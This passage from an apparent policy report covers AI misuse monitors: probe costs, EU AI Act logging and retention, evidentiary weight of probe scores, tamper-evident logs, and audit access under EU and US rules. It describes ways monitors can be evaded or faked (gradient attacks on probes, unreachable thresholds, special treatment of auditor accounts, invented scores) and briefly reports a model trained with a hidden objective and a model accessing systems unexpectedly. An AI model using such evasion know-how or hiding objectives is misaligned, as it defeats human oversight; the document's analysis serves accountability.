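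Switching reduces the value of monitoring APIs, but a cheap monitor can still be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, monitoring the example service prevented $10 million of expected harm a year. If blocked users go on to cause 40% of that harm with other models, the benefit falls to $6 million, still well above the $1 million cost of a probe and text classifier. Human review of every flag raises the system's cost to $8.6 million, which exceeds the benefit. The automatic monitor is worth its cost as long as less than 90% of the prevented harm moves to other models, but with full review the limit is 14%. The low cost of a probe therefore answers much of the objection about switching, although it doesn't ensure that anyone monitors open-weight models.

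The calculation leaves out one disadvantage of displacement. An API provider that detects misuse can suspend the account and perhaps alert the police, but it loses that chance when the person moves to a private machine. However, some people will not switch, because they act on impulse, lack the skill to run a model or need the newest model's abilities.

The Code's rules on model theft already reflect a version of the objection. Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable model can be downloaded. The Code has no such exemption for safety mitigations, so a signatory can't drop its monitor just because someone has released such a model.

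A duty on hosts would close part of the gap, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for most people to run. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), that model's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has, so most people who want to use such a model have to pay a host or rent machines. But a host in another country may ignore the duty, and the smaller models that people can run themselves keep improving. Ansari also describes networks that split each request among many people's computers, so that no single company runs the model.

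Companies that rent out machines could have a different duty, to verify their customers' identities. Ansari traces this idea to proposals that companies renting out computing for training advanced AI follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Only a few large customers train such models, and they are easy to identify because they rent machines for months. Extending the checks to customers who run finished models would cover many more people, since running a model may take only a few hours on rented machines. A regulator could limit the duty to rentals large enough for the biggest models. Identity checks wouldn't reveal what anyone did with a model, but they would give investigators somewhere to start after an attack and make it harder for a banned customer to return.

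Only conditions set at release can affect someone who runs a model entirely on their own equipment. Before publishing the weights, developers can reduce a dangerous skill or filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained-in refusal. Maier notes that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks, so a release condition should require testing what the finished model can do, including after fine-tuning.

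A delay would also give the developer time to learn from its own monitoring. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 24 and published the weights on November 4. In those eleven days, a service the size of the example would handle 110 million exchanges. A regulator could require the developer to run probes during such a period and to publish the weights only after reporting what people tried to do. Patient attackers would wait for the weights, so the developer would still need red-teamers to test what attackers might do with them.

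## Keeping monitor logs that can serve as evidence

A developer required to report what people tried to do with its model can report only what it recorded. Any duty to monitor has the same limit, because a probe leaves no trace in the answers it lets through. Someone investigating an attack months later depends on logs, which software writes automatically as it runs. A useful log of a probe's results takes up very little space, but the AI Act requires such logs only for high-risk systems. A logged score is also weaker evidence about the user than it may seem.

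### The AI Act's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by providers under Article 72 and by deployers under Article 26(5). Article 12 takes effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

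The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The company behind the exam-grading tool has to work out for itself which fields to log.

Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. According to activeMind.legal, Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both articles cover only logs the company controls, and both are subject to data protection law.

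The duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control, which leaves a gap when a business uses a model through an API. The tutor company controls its records of pupils' essays and grades, but the API provider holds any probe scores. Article 19 doesn't require the API provider to keep those scores, because it isn't the provider of the grading tool. The tutor company would need a contract that gives it the scores or obliges the API provider to store them. None of these articles applies outside high-risk uses, so the example service could lawfully run a probe on all 10 million daily exchanges without recording anything.

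### Whether a probe score is an "event"

Article 12 requires systems to record "events" but doesn't define the term. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body CEN, defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances. The related international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives threshold violations as an example of what can trigger a log entry, and its list of triggers from automated monitoring includes adversarial attacks. So if a high-risk system includes a probe, the probe's flags probably belong in the system's log, as long as the probe detects something relevant to that system's risks.

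Scores below the threshold are a harder case because both drafts have companies select events according to risk, and a company could argue for keeping only the flags. But then an investigator who finds no entry for an exchange can't tell whether the probe gave it a low score or wasn't running. CEN's definition of an event also covers an expected change that fails to occur, which would make a missing score an event. Khatri's library skips some activations by default when the probe is overloaded, and a good log would contain an entry for each skip.

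Neither standard is final. CEN sent its draft out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard had reached its final draft by June, so details from the 2025 version may have changed. *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, by Marcelin (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, notes that by late October the European bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The Act presumes that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the matching requirement, but companies have to design their logs without that presumption until the logging standard is ready.

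The CEN draft could also extend the six-month retention period. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

### A log entry, field by field

Suppose that a service runs the toy probe from the lock-picking example, and that the prompt scores 0.69. The entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can establish |
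|---|---|---|
| Time | March 2, 2028, 14:07:31.2 UTC | Whether the probe scored the exchange before the user got the answer |
| Model version | Hash of the weights | Which model wrote the answer, and whether anyone had tested the probe on it |
| Probe version | Hash of the probe file | Whether the company was running the probe that it had tested |
| Layer | 32 | Which activations to use when repeating the calculation |
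| Score | 0.69 | How strongly the probe reacted |
| Threshold | 0.60 | Whether the score should have raised a flag |
| Action taken | Answer paused, then released | What the service did about the flag |
| Reviewer's decision | Reviewer 17, 14:52, harmless: locksmith course | Whether a person looked at the flag, when, and what they concluded |

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so a hash identifies a model more reliably than a product name, which can stay the same through several updates. The log entry also needs a code for the exchange and one for the account.

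The threshold belongs in every entry because a company can change it at any time. If the company had told the regulator that its threshold was 0.6 and this entry showed 0.9, the investigator would know that someone had loosened the monitor. The version fields let the investigator compare the model version in the log with the one in the company's last test report. This matters because one model update cut a probe's detection rate by half in Shire and Kim's experiments.

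The log for a cascade needs to record a score for each stage. Anthropic's system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the text classifier 0.45, so a probe score of 0.9 and a classifier score of 0.2 combine to 0.585. With a threshold of 0.6, the exchange passes. If the log held only the combined score, nobody could see that the probe's score was high and that the classifier's low score had brought the total below the threshold.

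Companies may leave the reviewer's decision out of their logs because the software doesn't produce it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, since many serious failures come from confused delegation or weak oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight and that the evidence includes a named reviewer and a record of what happened. Logging when the reviewer opened each flag, as well as when they closed it, helps show how long they spent on it, since a reviewer who clears 300 flags in an hour averages 12 seconds on each.

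### Storing scores, text or activations

A company could instead keep the activations, so that an investigator could check every score. For a model with vectors of 8,192 entries at two bytes each, one layer takes 16,384 bytes per token. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 16 MB per exchange, or 164 TB a day for the example service. The table assumes that storage costs $20 per terabyte a month and that a token of text takes four bytes.

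| What the service keeps | Per exchange | Per day | Six months' worth | Monthly cost of holding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer | 16 MB | 164 TB | 30,000 TB | $600,000 |
| The same, for flagged exchanges only (0.05%) | 16 MB | 82 GB | 15 TB | $300 |
| Text of every exchange | 4 KB | 40 GB | 7.3 TB | $146 |
| Summary record of every exchange | 200 bytes | 2 GB | 0.4 TB | $7 |

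Keeping all the activations would cost $7.2 million a year, about seven times as much as the monitor's computing. The files would still cover only one layer, so an investigator couldn't use them to try a probe that reads a different layer. The summary record costs almost nothing to keep, and 200 bytes is enough for every field in the sample entry if the company stores the reviewer's reason as a code.

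Keeping the text is usually a better way to make scores checkable. An investigator can run a stored exchange through the model again to recompute the activations. The model's random word choice doesn't matter, because the recorded answer already fixes every word. The investigator can also run a newer probe on old exchanges to find cases the original missed.

However, this works only with exactly the same model and input. The company has to preserve the weights, the software that splits text into tokens and everything the model read, including hidden instructions, attached documents and any reasoning that the user never saw. If a customer fine-tuned the model, the company has to keep that version too. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB, which costs $40 a month to store at the same price, so storage is not an obstacle. But if a company deletes a model when retiring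 it, nobody can check the old scores. A rule could require companies to keep each model for as long as they keep the logs that refer to it.

Recomputed scores may also differ slightly from the originals, because rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles together. A score of 0.601 might come back as 0.599, on the other side of the threshold. A rule should therefore allow a small difference, such as 0.01, before treating a mismatch as a sign of a false record.

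### What a score proves

A score of 0.69 means that the activations resembled those of the harmful examples in training, not that there is a 69% chance the user was doing something wrong. The degree of resemblance has no fixed meaning until someone has measured the probe's error rates.

An investigator can use those error rates to work out how strong a flag is as evidence. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 91.4% of short attacks and 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, so a short attack was about 130 times as likely to trigger it as an ordinary prompt was. But it also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, which lowers the ratio to about 14 for those questions. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against a security engineer than against someone who rarely asks about security.

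Lawyers and juries can easily misread such figures. If a monitor flags one in every 2,000 harmless exchanges, a prosecutor might wrongly suggest that a defendant whose exchange was flagged has a one in 2,000 chance of being innocent. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, about 85% of the exchanges flagged by a monitor with that false-positive rate were harmless.

A score can't establish intent either. A novelist, a student and a poisoner could type the same question and get the same score. A score also doesn't show that harm followed, since the service may have blocked the answer or the user may not have acted on it. The police would need other evidence, starting with the conversation itself.

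The log is much stronger evidence of what the company did. It can show that the probe ran, that the score exceeded the threshold at 14:07 and that the service released the answer anyway. A regulator needs these facts to enforce a monitoring duty, and they hold whether or not the flag was right.

### How courts treat records made by machines

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a computer record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, a certificate from a qualified person can replace live testimony. Authentication establishes that the log entry is genuine, but not that the probe's result for the conversation was correct.

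The rule against hearsay keeps many statements made outside court out of evidence. US courts generally apply it to statements by people, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that it didn't cover a location marker that Google Earth had generated automatically. A probe's score in the log would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason. The reviewer's note is a person's statement, so it would need an exception, such as the one for routinely kept business records.

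A court may also ask whether the probe's method is reliable enough to put before a jury. In August 2025, the US federal courts' rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would hold machine output offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony. A party relying on a probe would then need the probe's error rates for the model version and threshold in use, which is another reason to record both.

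The Post Office scandal in Britain shows the danger of assuming that a computer is right. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors used figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, to convict more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and defendants could rarely get the records that could have shown a fault. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. Someone accused because of a probe's score should therefore be able to get the probe's test results and fault records as well as the log entry.

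### Making logs hard to alter

Engineers can make later changes to a log easy to detect by including in each new entry a hash of the one before it. If someone changes the 0.69 in Monday's log to 0.39, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could still rewrite every later entry to match, so it should send the last hash of each day, which is only 32 bytes, to the regulator or another outside party. The reviewer's decision comes after the score and has to go into a new entry, because editing the old one would break the chain.

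If the company arranges the hashes in a tree, it can show that an entry belongs to a day's log without revealing the other 9,999,999 entries. It only has to hand over the entry and 24 hashes.

Neither method stops a company from writing false entries. It could record a low score for every exchange without running the probe, and the chain would preserve the false scores. Marino and Lane describe it as an open problem to check information from an untrusted source without direct access to what the information describes. Missing entries are easier to catch. If the example service bills customers for 10 million exchanges and its log has 9.4 million entries, the probe didn't score 600,000 exchanges. Logs are even harder to check when people run an open-weight model themselves, because they control the whole log and have no customer bills to compare it with.

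### The incentive to record nothing

Detailed logs help people who sue the company that keeps them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Another company's lawyers could read that complaint and recommend a monitor that blocks answers but saves no scores.

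US courts can penalise a company for destroying electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, but this rule doesn't cover records the company never made. A legislature that wants monitor logs to exist therefore has to require companies to create them.

A logging duty can also affect later lawsuits. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. Where a logging duty applies, a company that keeps no logs could therefore fare worse in court than one whose logs show some mistakes. A legislature could further reduce the incentive not to keep logs by providing that a flag alone doesn't prove the company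 knew of a danger, since most flags may be wrong.

### Data protection and how long to keep logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which almost certainly includes a probe score linked to an account. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a probe score is a similar judgement on what someone wrote. The GDPR still applies if the company replaces the account name with a code but can look up the name. A score for suicidal thoughts may also count as health data, which gets stricter protection.

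Stored activations can reveal the text of a conversation, even though they look anonymous. In most language models, the vector for the first token depends only on that token. Someone with the weights can try every possible first token until the numbers match, then do the same for the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering an exchange of 1,000 tokens would take at most 100 million trials. Stored activations therefore need about as much protection as the conversation itself, and they take up roughly 4,000 times the space.

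The GDPR also requires data minimisation, meaning that a company may keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. Companies can comply more easily when a law specifies which fields to log and how long to keep them, because they can point to a legal obligation, but few such laws exist. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology.

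Companies currently delete most text well before six months. In 2025, OpenAI kept API customers' abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic has a similar 30-day requirement for its most capable models. Under its 2025 consumer policy, however, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

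A 30-day retention period is often too short for an investigation. The RubyGems incident came to light about four months after it happened, so logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted about three months before then.

On the other hand, anything a company stores can end up in an unrelated dispute. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The users were not parties to the case, and the order remained in force until late September.

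Zero-retention contracts leave the API provider with scores but no text, so it can show what its monitor did but can't check whether a flag was right. The customer often has the text, since a hospital, for example, may keep its own copy of each exchange. If the provider's log entry includes a hash of the text, the hospital can later prove that its copy is the one the monitor scored, and an investigator can recompute the score from it. The provider should add a random number to the text before hashing it, and the hospital should keep that number. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash.

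A schedule for the example service could keep less sensitive records for longer.

| Record | How long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account code for each exchange | 30 days | Finding accounts that try the same attack repeatedly |
| Summary record of each exchange, without the account code | Six months | Showing that the probe ran, and at what threshold |
| Text and account code of flagged exchanges | Six months | Recomputing scores and judging whether flags were right |
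| Text and activations in an open investigation | Until the case closes | Preserving evidence |
| Daily totals and hashes | Several years | Detecting changes to the other records |

The account codes need to be in separate files, so that deleting them after 30 days doesn't break the chain of hashes. Customers with zero retention would keep the text in the third row themselves. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft allows third parties access to logs only if they can store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them. A regulator's own computers would also have to meet this condition.

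## Checking monitors through audits and access to model internals

A company can keep complete, accurate logs of a monitor that never stops an answer. Suppose the example service runs a probe on all 10 million daily exchanges but sets the threshold at 0.9999, a score no exchange ever reaches. Nobody complains about wrong flags because the probe flags nothing. Someone outside the company has to check for this, and companies and researchers disagree about how much that person should see.

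An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights or activations. A company can also share the probe's scores, the threshold and the logs without revealing the model, and an auditor can do most of a monitor audit with these.

### An audit, step by step

| Step | Are inputs and outputs enough? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
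| Confirm that the probe runs on all traffic | No | Server settings; log and billing totals |
| Test it on data the company has not seen | Only for the service as a whole | The probe's score for each test prompt |
| Inspect the threshold | No | Current settings, past changes and exemptions |
| Sample logs and review decisions | No | Logs and conversations; white-box access to recompute scores |
| Retest after model updates | Only for the service as a whole | Notice of each update, and new scores |

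To check whether the probe runs on all traffic, the auditor can send prompts that it should flag and see which ones get an answer. If the probe is off on servers that handle 1% of traffic, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 prompts will reach those servers (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The prompts have to come from ordinary accounts, because an AI company could apply a strict threshold to the auditor's account and a loose one to everyone else's. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test.

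A blocked prompt doesn't prove that the probe is running, because a text classifier may have caught the prompt or the model may have refused on its own. The auditor therefore also needs to read the settings of the serving software and compare the number of logged probe scores with the number of exchanges billed. Antivirus makers have a simpler check, a harmless test file that their products treat as a virus. A regulator could require a similar test phrase for probes, although a company could program its servers to react to the phrase even with the probe switched off.

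The model's own refusals also distort accuracy tests. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful prompts and the model refuses 900 of them on its own. Even if the probe never flags anything, the service would stop 90% of the prompts, enough to meet the illustrative accuracy standard for misuse if the auditor counted refusals as catches. The auditor would see the problem in the probe's scores. The auditor could instead attach the probe to a version of the model that complies with every request, but training a model to comply changes its activations, so the probe might behave differently there. The auditor also needs new prompts for each test if the company can keep the old ones and train on them.

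An auditor can read the threshold in the settings, but also needs the record of past changes, because a company could lower the threshold for the inspection and raise it the next day. The auditor can also check how many flags the monitor raises. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would raise about 5,000 wrong flags a day on the example service even if nobody misused it. If the log shows only 40 flags a day, either the threshold is higher than the one the company tested or the probe isn't running on all traffic. The auditor should also ask which accounts are exempt. A company may have good reason to use a higher threshold for vetted security researchers, but an exemption for its biggest customers would be harder to defend.

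To check human review, the auditor can draw 400 past decisions at random and have a second expert judge each case without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If the two disagree on 40, the disagreement rate is 10%, give or take three percentage points. At five minutes a case, the second review takes about 33 hours. The auditor can also read exchanges that the probe scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are easier to find than in a random sample drawn from millions of exchanges. This won't reveal harmful exchanges that the probe scored very low.

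An auditor who wants to check that the logged scores are genuine needs white-box access, because someone has to recompute the scores from stored exchanges. If the company invented 1% of its scores, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one invented score. The company can recompute the sample on its own machines while the auditor watches, but then the auditor has to trust the company's software.

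Annual audits may be too infrequent, because a model update can make a probe much less accurate and the audit's certificate could be out of date within weeks. The company could run the standard tests itself after every update and send the auditor the scores, and the auditor could repeat a few tests without warning.

### The argument for white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model, an argument that regulators and researchers now draw on. Auditors of leading models had mostly relied on queries alone, which can miss failures that no one thinks to ask about. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, they can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. The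 paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the company's own test results. Most of the monitoring audit described above depends on this kind of access.

Access to a model's weights lets an auditor attack a probe with far fewer tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt has about 3 million versions that differ by one token. An auditor limited to queries has to try them one at a time. An auditor with the weights can compute gradients to estimate how much each change would lower the probe's score, then test only the most promising few. The result is a worst case for a closed model, because attackers using its API can't compute gradients, but it is realistic for an open-weight model with a published probe.

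*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries produce concrete evidence about a particular system, work with any design and carry less risk than handing over weights. The paper adds that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For a monitor, that holds only if the company can't tell the auditor's queries from a customer's. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, and a good audit of a monitor would combine disguised queries with inspection of the system's internals.

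Some practical evidence has emerged since. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only API access and failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but the fourth team also lacked the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much access to the weights alone helped. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal AI agents.

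### Evaluators' access under the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives outside evaluators two sets of access rights, and only one mentions activations.

| | After release (Measure 3.5) | Formal model evaluations (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | The most capable version on the market, and the matching one with the fewest safety mitigations | Whatever is adequate, including the version with the fewest mitigations, as appropriate |
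| Chains of thought | Yes, if available | As appropriate |
| Activations and gradients | Not listed | As appropriate |
| Time | Not specified | At least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases |
| Cost to the evaluator | Free access | The company ensures adequate computing and engineering support |

Formal evaluations take place at least before a model's release, and Appendix 3.3 requires them to assess whether safety mitigations "work as planned". An evaluator testing a probe would have a strong argument for seeing activations at that stage. Appendix 3.4 mentions activations after the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing the minimum required. But "as appropriate" also follows that word, which gives the company room to refuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares AI companies' testing with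 these appendices, treats activations as an example of adequate access.

Once the model is on the market and the probe is screening real users, Measure 3.5 lets a company limit evaluators to API access. Evaluators therefore have the weakest access rights when a monitor most needs checking. The model version with the fewest mitigations is also of limited use for checking the monitor, because the company may have removed the monitor from it.

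Other provisions bar a company from delaying an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, and from retaliating against evaluators who follow the rules. The company also can't store or analyse the inputs from formal external evaluations without the evaluators' permission, which keeps it from training a probe on the test inputs. Evaluators who want to test a probe will have to give partial permission, since a probe analyses every input.

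A signatory to the Code can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The public may learn little whether or not an outside evaluation takes place. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

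### What industry objected to

While the Code was in draft, companies argued that it offered outside evaluators too much access and support. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access along with time, engineering support and computing resources. It said this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It recommended recognising outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) as alternatives.

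The paper also argued that developers' duty to monitor models after release should be limited because such monitoring raises privacy problems and can conflict with the requirements of customers in regulated industries. According to the paper, investigating reports from the businesses that use a model would be enough.

The final text partly addresses these objections. It provides for "adequate" access and directs companies to consider the security risks of giving evaluators more. It lists bug bounties among its example monitoring methods, but keeps outside evaluation as a separate requirement. That separation is right for monitors, because someone seeking a bounty can find a prompt that gets past a probe but can't discover that the company switched the probe off for a tenth of its traffic. A company that relies on customer reports will also hear nothing from customers who are misusing the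 model.

### The Commission's power to look inside

The EU can also demand access itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a company's model if the company's answers to the Commission's requests for information are insufficient, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Before an evaluation, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

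Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission may request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. That would include activations, although the regulation doesn't name them. The Commission may also request every level of access that the company's employees have. Officials could therefore carry out all five steps of the audit, including reading the server settings.

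The Commission can make a company disable any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This keeps the test secret, but it also prevents evaluators from checking whether a monitor writes accurate logs. To check that, they would have to run part of the test with logging on.

Before appointing an outside expert under the regulation, the Commission considers whether the expert has had contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Since few people outside AI companies know how to audit a probe, a strict reading of this rule could exclude many of the best-qualified experts.

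Article 92 applies to providers of general-purpose models, so it probably doesn't apply to a host that runs someone else's open-weight model. The Commission could download the weights without asking anyone, but it would need another legal power to inspect the host's monitor.

Staffing limits what the Commission can do with these powers. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted further criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

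If one audit takes five people 20 working days, it uses 100 person-days. A unit of 36 people, each working 220 days a year, has 7,920 person-days. Auditing 15 models once a year would take 1,500 person-days, less than a fifth of the unit's time. Repeating the full audit after monthly updates would take 18,000 person-days a year, or about 82 people working full-time. The unit could manage annual audits of the largest providers, but it would have to leave most retesting to software or outside auditors.

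Employees can help check monitors between audits, because they would know if someone raised a threshold to reduce complaints. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but leaves out an important kind of evidence. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. For example, an auditor can read a probe's threshold of 0.6 in a settings file, but needs a written explanation to learn whether the company chose it to catch more attacks or to lose fewer customers. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices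 visible without dictating them. It also reports a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would let officials see these decisions as companies make them.

### Auditors and inspectors in the United States

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates.

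| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no set date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract. These commitments don't specify what the auditor may inspect, so an auditor limited to API queries would satisfy them as well as one who could read activations. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. By comparison, the EU Code requires outside evaluators to be financially independent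 of the company, but it doesn't explain how that applies to fees.

The controls have a narrower purpose than "model safety" suggests. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, in which the model itself misbehaved. A company could meet that aim without monitoring what its customers ask for. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item from IT之家 that relays Semafor's reporting, says the controls are also supposed to cover "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined.

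Three proposals before Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how closely officials could observe a company, and so in what officials might learn about its monitors.

| Proposal | Approach | What officials might see of a monitor |
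|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Test results and auditors' reports |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Evidence about the monitor at the time of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Settings and logs, if the evaluators' access extends to them |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, has since revised it. Independent auditors could report a probe's error rates, but without a federal standard the regulator would have nothing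 to compare them with.

Approval before release, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, gives the government more leverage. But a company can change the monitor's threshold in seconds the day after approval. A licence would protect against this only if it required the company to report changes to the monitor and let officials retest it.

Resident evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be in the best position to notice such changes. US regulators have long stationed examiners similarly at the largest banks. Examiners who spend years at one company can come to share its views, so a regulator might rotate them. Most of the proposal's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

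### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access. A stolen copy of the weights would let a competitor or hostile government run the model without any monitor, and auditors who copy logs may expose users' conversations. There are three main ways to reduce these risks.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site access | Almost anything the company's staff could find out | Usable now | Auditors have to trust the company's machines, or bring their own software |
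| Secure enclave | That a server loaded the approved probe and threshold | Hardware on sale; needs adapting for audits | Someone with physical access may be able to forge the evidence |
| Cryptographic proof | That a score came from a particular model and input | Research stage for large models | Far too slow for all traffic |

On-site access is the simplest option. The auditor works in the company's offices on a computer without an internet connection and leaves with only test results and notes. The Code already accepts on-site access and company-supplied hardware as ways to give evaluators access. This method suits an annual audit, but the auditor can't see what happens after leaving.

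A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can provide daily evidence of which software a server has loaded. It is a protected part of a chip that even the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor can approve a version of the serving software, with its probe and threshold, without seeing the weights, and a matching hash then shows that the server loaded that version.

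Nvidia's AI chips have supported enclaves since the H100 generation. Since 2024, Apple has used a similar method to make its devices send certain AI requests only to servers running software that Apple has made public for inspection. The Code also recommends enclaves, as appropriate, but to protect weights from theft rather than for auditing.

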